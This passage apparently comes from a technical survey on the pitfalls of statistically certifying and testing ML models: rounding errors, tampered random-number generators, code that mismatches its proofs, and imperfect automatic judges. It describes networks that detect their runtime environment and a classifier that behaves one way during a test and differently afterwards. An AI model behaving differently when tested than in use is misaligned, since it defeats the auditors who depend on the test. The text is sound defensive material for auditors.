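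His repair calculates how far rounding can move the network's scores anywhere within the radius and requires a correspondingly larger gap. It rejected every certificate that the search had disproved and took milliseconds per image. It certified somewhat fewer images, with a noticeable loss only on CIFAR-10. The proofs are machine-checked, but the experiments used a separate implementation that has no such proof.

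A test that runs the deployed network doesn't need this repair, but its result applies only to the version the tester ran. If a company tests a network in 32-bit arithmetic and deploys it in 16-bit arithmetic, some answers may change, and p may change too. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the environment they run in, which shows that a dishonest supplier can make this difference as large as they like.

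### Tampered random numbers

All sampling methods rely on a random-number generator, usually one from a software library. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, examined what happens to smoothing certificates when an attacker alters the generator so that its noise is not quite Gaussian. If the altered noise avoids the directions in which the network fails, the top class gets too many votes and the certified radius is too large.

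They first replaced the Gaussian noise with another distribution. With uniform noise, the smoothed classifier labelled only 140 of 500 CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 374 with Gaussian noise, so a user would probably notice. They then made small changes inside a widely used generator, which affected accuracy much less. The altered generator still passed the standard randomness tests from NIST, the US standards agency, at their default settings.

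The most effective of these changes inflated the radius by more than half for 28% of the images whose predicted label stayed the same. The largest increase was a factor of 81. With σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies, no radius can exceed 0.80, so this image's correct radius must have been below 0.01. Increases this large are possible only for images that had almost no certified robustness.

The repair for rounding errors doesn't prevent this attack, because it relies on a source of fair coin flips. A smaller δ doesn't prevent it either, because the bound applies only to draws from the intended distribution. An auditor can reduce the risk by generating the noise on separate equipment, checking its distribution directly, and repeating some certificates with an unrelated generator. The auditor should use these repeats only to check the equipment, not to pick the better result.

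### Programs that don't match the proof

A program can also compute a valid bound on the wrong quantity. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* reports an example in the released code of AuditVotes, a certification method that discards low-confidence predictions before counting votes. The code estimates the top class's share of the remaining votes and uses it in the smoothing formula, but the proof concerns the probability that a noisy copy both passes the filter and receives that label.

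Calculating the radius from only the surviving copies can greatly overstate it. Suppose 60% of noisy copies survive and 99% of these get the same label. With σ = 0.5, a share of 0.99 gives a radius of 1.16. But only 59.4% of all copies survive and get this label, and 0.6% survive and get another, so the general form of the smoothing theorem supports a radius of only 0.69. Sampling more copies would not correct the radius, because it would only make the estimate of the share among survivors more precise.

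*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) warns that a certificate may be invalid if the noise changes with the input or the perturbation, because the smoothing theorem requires the same noise throughout the ball. Earlier methods avoid this by fixing the noise distribution or storing previous certificates, which reduces performance somewhat.

The proofs also assume that the network keeps no memory of earlier tests. Voráček and Hein give the example of a classifier that returns one label for its first million calls and another afterwards. It would pass any test of 100,000 draws and then behave differently in use. The same problem can occur by accident in a chatbot that stores information between conversations, so a tester should reset it before each trial.

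### An imperfect judge

Webb and colleagues assume that the tester can determine exactly whether an output violates the property. This is easy when the property concerns a classifier's label. For free text, testers often use an automatic judge, such as another language model, and the judge makes mistakes.

Let m be the share of violations that the judge misses, and f the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. The probability that it flags a random answer is

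q = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p).

A sampling bound applies to q. Because q is at least (1 − m)p, an upper bound q_U on the flagged rate gives

p ≤ q_U / (1 − m).

If the judge misses 10% of violations, the tester divides the upper bound on the flag rate, q, by 0.9 to get the upper bound on the violation rate, p. After 4,603 answers without a flag, q is below 0.001 at 99% confidence, so p is below 0.00111. To show that p is below 0.001 at the same confidence, the tester needs q to be below 0.0009, which takes 5,115 answers without a flag.

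The 10% miss rate usually comes from a sample too. Suppose people collect 200 known violations and the judge misses 20 of them. The tester can allow an error probability of 0.005 for the miss rate and 0.005 for the flagged rate, for a total of 1%. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the miss rate m is then 16.7%, and the test needs about 6,360 answers without a flag. Uncertainty about the judge therefore increases the required number of answers more than the 10% miss rate does.

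False alarms don't invalidate an upper bound on p, but they can make it too high to be useful. If p is 0.001 and the judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers, about 92% of its flags are false alarms, which people can remove by reviewing the flagged answers. False alarms are the main danger for a lower bound on p. If the judge flags at least 4% of all answers but may flag up to 3% of acceptable ones, we can only conclude that p is at least about 1%.

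The correction for misses also requires the 200 known violations to resemble those that the test would produce. This is a strong assumption, because people can only collect violations that someone has already recognised. Suppose the judge misses 10% of familiar violations and all violations of an unfamiliar kind, and half of the model's violations are unfamiliar. The judge then misses 55% of all violations, so 4,603 answers without a flag support only p < 0.0022.

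People can look for unfamiliar violations by reading a random sample of the answers that the judge passed. But if they read 500 and find no violation, they can conclude with 99% confidence only that fewer than 0.92% of passed answers are violations. To lower that limit to 0.1%, they would have to read 4,603 answers without finding a violation, the same number they would need without an automatic judge.
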